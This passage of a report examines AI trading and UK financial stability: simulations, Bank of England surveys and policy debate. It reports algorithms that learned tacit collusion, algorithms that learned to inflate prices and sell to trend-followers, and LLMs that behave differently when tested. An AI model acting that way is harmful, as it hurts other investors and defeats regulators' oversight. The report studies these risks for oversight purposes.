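A similar learning error can lead to collusion. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which a few speculators know an asset's true value and trade on it. They can earn more if they all trade less. Suppose two speculators know that an asset priced at 100 is worth 110, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. If they compete, each buys about 3.3 units and earns 11.1. If both buy only 2.5, each earns 12.5. The price rises to 105 rather than 106.7, so everyone else learns less from it about the asset's value.

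Either speculator could earn about 14 by buying 3.75 units while the other holds back, so something has to keep them both cautious. Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning algorithms that could not communicate. Each could see its own profits, the last price, and the asset's last and current values. Across a wide range of conditions, the algorithms earned more than they would have under competition, and they did so in two ways.

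When there is little random trading, and many investors ignore news and buy when the price is low, traders can tell from the price whether someone has traded aggressively. The algorithms learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one. The aggressive trading works like the punishment in the standard theory of tacit collusion. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

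When there is a lot of random trading, prices reveal too little for this to work. But an aggressive trade sometimes does badly because random traders happen to push the price the wrong way. The algorithm then lowers its estimate of the profit from aggressive trading and stops trying it, much like the fund investors who lost money in a default. All the algorithms end up trading cautiously without any threat of punishment, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". A later summary, *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), reported that the algorithms made collusive profits when the amount of random trading was low and when it was high, but not in between.

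Collusion through learning errors would probably be harder to sustain in a real market. Its participants don't punish a firm that trades more aggressively, so a firm with a better learning method could take its rivals' profits. Collusion enforced by punishment is more robust against such a firm.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion requires an agreement, and that Dou and colleagues themselves say there was none. This distinction matters for the law, but the resulting loss of liquidity matters for financial stability whether or not the behaviour is called collusion. LLMs may be able to do something similar. Anand and colleagues cite an experiment by Fish and colleagues (2024) in which LLMs that set prices learned to collude, but it studied competition between sellers of goods, so it is weaker evidence about trading.

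*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026) is the closest test of the committee's claim that models might profit from stress. Its learning algorithms can plan ahead. They trade in a market with investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, and with traders who have limited means to correct mispricing. When there was enough trend-following, the algorithms learned, without communicating, to push the price too high together and then sell to the trend-followers before it fell back. They could also do this in reverse.

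In Goldstein's example, the algorithms exaggerate a real rise in the asset's value, which is close to Hall's claim that models could learn to amplify a shock. The experiment shows that algorithms can learn such a strategy, but not that they could find it in a real market, where they would have far fewer chances to practise and the trend-followers might stop being fooled.

### How well the results apply to real markets

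Goldstein argues that these experiments tell us more about real markets than experiments on people do, because an algorithm does not know whether it is in a laboratory. This is reasonable for a Q-learning algorithm, but less so for LLMs, some of which behave differently when they are being tested. Even if an agent behaves the same way in an experiment as in a real market, the market around it may be very different. The researchers choose who else trades and how much each order moves the price, and in some runs AI agents make up the whole market. The agents in the simulated LLM markets above did not trade with borrowed money, so none of those markets could produce a fire sale.

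Some evidence comes from LLMs trading real money. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two groups of agents that their company ran in cryptocurrency markets. In one, users funded 3,505 accounts that traded for 21 days. The researchers also replayed 416 real situations to several leading models and found no significant difference in the quality of the models' decisions. If this is true elsewhere, firms have less reason to all switch to whichever model is best, as Hall feared they would. But small cryptocurrency markets are very different from the gilt market, and the researchers were studying their own product.

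The experiments are most useful for finding which designs and conditions lead to trouble. No simulation can establish how many firms will let AI agents trade, how much they will borrow, or how often a person will step in.

### Project Logos

In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced *Project Logos* (2026), a joint experiment with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The partners plan to build a simulated market in which LLMs act as portfolio managers, and to compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. They want to see how the LLMs interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints over time.

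The BIS lists five aims: to observe the agents, compare them with the rule-based managers, identify what makes their behaviour correlated, examine whether they amplify stress, and explore ways of changing their behaviour. It plans to produce a working prototype and a report. In June it listed the project as ongoing and gave no results.

According to Anand and colleagues, Lopez-Lira (2025) had already built an open-source simulated market in which LLMs trade against value investors, trend-followers, market makers and contrarians. Logos could add a direct comparison between LLMs and simpler managers facing the same shock. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether the LLMs caused any correlated selling or whether other managers would have sold too. The BIS did not say in its announcement whether the managers could borrow, which would greatly affect how much researchers can learn from the simulation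 about fire sales.

The Bank also hopes to use this work to test safeguards. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) suggested exploring whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. An agent might, for example, weigh its profits against the harm its selling does to the rest of the market. A firm that did this alone would probably earn less than its rivals, so the rule would have to apply to all firms. The wording would matter too. In the Federal Reserve experiment, a general instruction to maximise profits had little effect, but specific advice about each trade changed the results a lot. Telling an agent to "support financial stability" might therefore be less effective than giving it a precise limit on how much it can sell while prices are falling.

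Breeden's other suggestion was a safeguard similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, which would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. In the market that Ross and colleagues flooded with false commentary, a pause could have helped if someone had used it to correct the commentary. A pause would do little against tacit collusion, which need not cause a sudden fall in prices. Agents might also learn to sell early when they expect trading to stop, which a simulation could test before anyone relies on the safeguard.

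## What the Bank has learned from trading firms

Simulations cannot show how firms use AI in practice, so the Bank has also asked firms directly. For its April 2025 report, it talked to principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, often at high speed, and to hedge funds that follow systematic, quantitative strategies. The Bank summarised these talks in the report's Box A, describing what was typical without giving figures. It did not name the firms or say how many it talked to.

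### How trading firms used AI in 2025

Trading firms have used quantitative techniques for decades, and some have moved from simple statistical models to decision trees and neural networks. The models are best at narrow tasks, such as predicting the price of a share. A firm trains the model on past prices, usually by minimising the average squared error. The firm then adds constraints for risk and for how long it wants to hold a position. If it already owns too much of a share, for example, it might not buy more even when the model predicts that the price will rise.

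The Bank of England concluded from the firms' experiments that no technique was generally better than the others, or than firms' older strategies. This is some evidence against Hall's prediction that firms would all switch to the best design, since no design was best in April 2025. But the Bank thought firms might use neural networks more in the longer term.

Firms that build their models in-house, as these mostly did, can still make similar forecasts, because they may train on the same price history for the same goal. Suppose that each firm's forecast has two parts: the truly predictable part of the price change, with variance S, and the firm's own independent error, with variance E. The correlation between any two firms' forecasts is then

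S/(S + E)

If E equals S, the correlation is 0.5. If every firm improves its model until E is a quarter of S, the correlation rises to 0.8 because the forecasts are all closer to the right answer. The firms' trades would probably be less alike than their forecasts, since firms have different risk limits and time horizons, but Box A has no evidence on how much less.

Firms that used neural networks mostly ran them as rules-based systems with a "human in the loop", meaning that people had some input into what the system did. Models that trade by themselves were still experimental. Such a model has to decide when to buy and how much, adapt to other traders, balance risks across a portfolio and stay within the law. Learning to do all this takes far more good data. Firms have plenty of data on shares, currencies and exchange-traded derivatives, but data are scarce in many other markets. A neural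 network may also behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those it trained on, such as much higher volatility. The firm could then lose a lot of money without its risk managers understanding why the model had taken the position.

The shortage of data should slow autonomous trading in some of the markets where a fire sale would do the most damage. Corporate bonds, for instance, trade much less often than shares, and in the Bank's 2024 exercise there were not enough buyers for them. But hedge funds can carry stress from one market to another. In March 2026 the Bank's committee noted that funds with positions in both shares and gilts might sell gilts after a sharp fall in share prices. Models that trade only shares could therefore contribute to a fall in gilts.

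Trading firms are interested in doing more with AI. The Bank of England cited an IMF finding that over half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI. But patents show what firms are researching, and many never lead to anything a firm uses.

### What the surveys found

The Bank and the FCA first surveyed financial firms about AI in 2019 and now do so every two years. In the 2024 survey, only 2% of the uses of AI were fully autonomous, but 55% involved some automated decision-making. These percentages count every use equally, so a filter that blocks suspicious card payments would count as much as a model that trades billions of pounds of gilts. The most common current or planned uses were improving internal processes, detecting fraud, customer support and cybersecurity.

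The 2026 survey, which the regulators published on 26 October, asked about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 105 of the 196 respondents completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. Firms could report agents at more than one level of autonomy.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms | Approximate number of firms |
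|---|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The 2% in this table is a share of firms, whereas the 2% in 2024 was a share of uses, so the figures don't show that autonomy stayed the same over the two years. The last row contains only about two firms, so one more would raise the figure to 3%.

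At most 9% of firms, or about nine, expected to be using agents within the next year for tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites a November 2026 Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. People still do not place all the trades, because algorithms that follow fixed rules have traded for many years. Firms may not think of these algorithms as agents.

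The low figures for autonomy are reassuring about models that seek out stress or collude, because those risks depend on models acting on their own, but less so about correlated positions. If many fund managers ask the same LLM to summarise the same news, they might reach similar conclusions and place similar orders, even with a person making every decision. Suppose a shared research tool accounts for a tenth of the variance in the orders of each of 100 traders, and the orders are otherwise independent. The correlation between any two traders' orders is 0.1, and the total for all 100 swings more than three times as widely as it would without the tool. Four fifths of the firms in the full survey already used agents to support decisions.

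Firms are also relying more on outside suppliers. DIGIT reported that third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to 凤凰网. These figures cover all of finance, and trading firms may still build most of their price-prediction models. But few trading firms could afford to train a leading LLM. If they start to build trading agents on LLMs, most will probably have to choose from the same few models. Their trades could then become correlated through shared vendors, which Box A made look unlikely.

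The industry's opinion of the risks depends on who is asking and about what. The top risk in the IMF's 2024 outreach was herding and market concentration. This combines two different worries, since someone who fears that a few large firms will dominate a market may not expect traders to behave alike. In the 2026 survey, financial firms of all kinds named the amplification of cyber risk as the most significant systemic concern. The two exercises covered different people and different questions, so the results don't show that firms had stopped worrying about herding.

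### What interviews and surveys can miss

The survey covers firms that the Bank or the FCA regulates, so it probably misses some others that trade in UK markets, such as a New York hedge fund that borrows against gilts. The Bank tries to fill this gap with market intelligence. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) describes occasional rounds of meetings about AI in markets, held particularly to hear from firms the Bank does not regulate. These meetings can go into more depth than a questionnaire, but firms choose what to reveal, and a firm with a profitable strategy has good reason to be vague about it.

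A percentage of firms is also a poor guide to the size of their positions. The survey result would be 2% whether the two firms with broadly autonomous agents were small insurers, which hardly matter to the gilt market, or two of the few hedge funds that borrow heavily against gilts, which could matter a great deal.

The Bank's data on positions are much better for this purpose and arrive faster. By the end of March 2026, the FPC could see that hedge funds had deleveraged after war broke out in the Middle East a month earlier. Most of the deleveraging was in short-dated bonds, according to the Bank. Two-year yields rose by one percentage point in the UK, against 0.72 points in Germany and 0.61 in the US. But to link AI to a fall in prices, the Bank would have to combine these data with information about how each firm made its decisions, which the survey collects only every two years.

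Behaviour in a crisis is even harder to learn about by asking firms. A firm can describe how it designed a model, but if neural networks behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions, as Box A suggests, the firm may not know what its model would do. Managers also cannot report collusion they have not noticed. Even the effects of human control are uncertain. If prices fall very quickly, many managers might switch off their models at the same time, which would stop some of the selling but also remove buyers when the market most needs them.

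A system-wide exercise like the one in 2024 would avoid some of these problems, because firms respond to a specific shock and then, once they learn what others did, respond again. Firms that use trading models could run them on the scenario instead of guessing. The quality of the answers would still depend on the scenario, but they would be more informative than answers to a survey question about autonomy.

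### How the official view has changed

Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, which was consistent with Box A. The committee still made its "wait-and-see" charge in January 2026, and recommended that the Bank and the FCA "must conduct AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might cause.

In the reply of 1 April, Breeden agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable but did not promise a separate AI stress test for markets. The Bank would use AI scenarios to inform its existing tests, include them in cyber and operational exercises, and work with other central banks to simulate AI traders. Breeden also pointed to the AI Consortium, a group of experts from finance, technology and academia that the Bank and the FCA set up in May 2025. Its members were studying how AI might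 speed up contagion in financial markets. They were also studying firms' dependence on a few suppliers, generative AI that is hard to explain, and the spread of AI into uses such as trading and credit. The Consortium planned to publish a report in 2026.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as action. The Bank was doing a lot of research, so calling its approach "wait and see" was somewhat unfair. But none of the work on AI trading that Breeden described placed a new limit on what trading firms could do. Whether that was a mistake depends on how quickly firms are likely to adopt autonomous trading, and how much warning the Bank would get.

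At its meeting on 27 March, the FPC found little evidence that firms used advanced AI in core trading and investment, or in any other way that would present systemic risk. The Bank of England said one important reason was that firms thought the risks of using models they could not interpret or predict outweighed the gains. The FPC thought the danger was likely to grow, "potentially rapidly", because better technology could change how firms weigh those risks and gains.

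This reasoning suggests that adoption could be sudden. Autonomous trading would probably spread gradually if each firm faced its own obstacle, but if many firms are waiting for more reliable models, a single new model could lead a lot of them to start within a few months. They might then all use that model, which would also make their positions more correlated.

Also, firms' caution protects the market only when a model's faults hurt the firm that owns it. The FPC warned that firms might not consider the harm that agents do to others, such as making markets more prone to sharp movements. A model like Hall's Flo could pass its firm's tests and still make a crisis worse. The FPC therefore asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

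In June, Breeden still thought that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but said this "could change quickly". Breeden cited a practitioners' review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, so the judgement again rested on what market participants said about themselves. The length of software task that the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. At the faster rate, it would grow 64-fold in the two years between surveys. These tasks test skill at software rather than trading, but a survey every two years is clearly too slow to be the Bank's main source of warning.

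The Bank's view of human oversight has changed more than its view of how much firms use AI. In Box A, AI trading seemed to be under control partly because there was a human in the loop. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that by February 2026 industry participants were telling the Bank that this kind of control was under strain. In the June speech, Breeden said that relying on a person to check everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic". An agent that makes one decision a second would make 30,600 during a London trading day of eight and a half hours, and a person who spent a minute on each could check 510.

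Breeden concluded that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed. She also concluded that the authorities should ask whether the system can observe and contain what models do, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. *The Mills Review*, from the FCA, similarly says that risks shift from harm within one firm towards harm to the whole system as firms delegate more to AI, but that this is no reason to rush to write rules.

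In its July *Financial Stability Report*, the FPC was more worried about what advances in AI would do to cyber security. In the summary, it warned that "correlated momentum-driven positions" could worsen a fall in share prices, and that hedge funds had borrowed much more to invest in shares. But the Bank was describing investors who had bought shares in AI companies as their prices rose, and did not suggest that AI had chosen the positions.

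By October the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). This brought the Bank closer to what the MPs had asked for in January.

In November, the FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited, Business Quarter reported. But it had become more concerned about the technology. Agents had grown more sophisticated since July, and recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents, according to the Bank of England. The concern about groups is particularly relevant to trading, because a firm can test its own agent thoroughly without learning how it will behave among other firms' agents. Hall's warning about trading agents earlier that month therefore concerned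 something the Bank had good reason to expect but had not yet observed in UK markets.

The FPC also raised unresolved questions about who is accountable, and who should pay compensation, when an automated transaction goes wrong. Business Quarter reported that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, on whose behalf and with what authority. The FPC was discussing agents that act for consumers, but similar records for trades would let the Bank work out, after a sudden fall in prices, how much of the selling came from AI, which it has no way to do at present.
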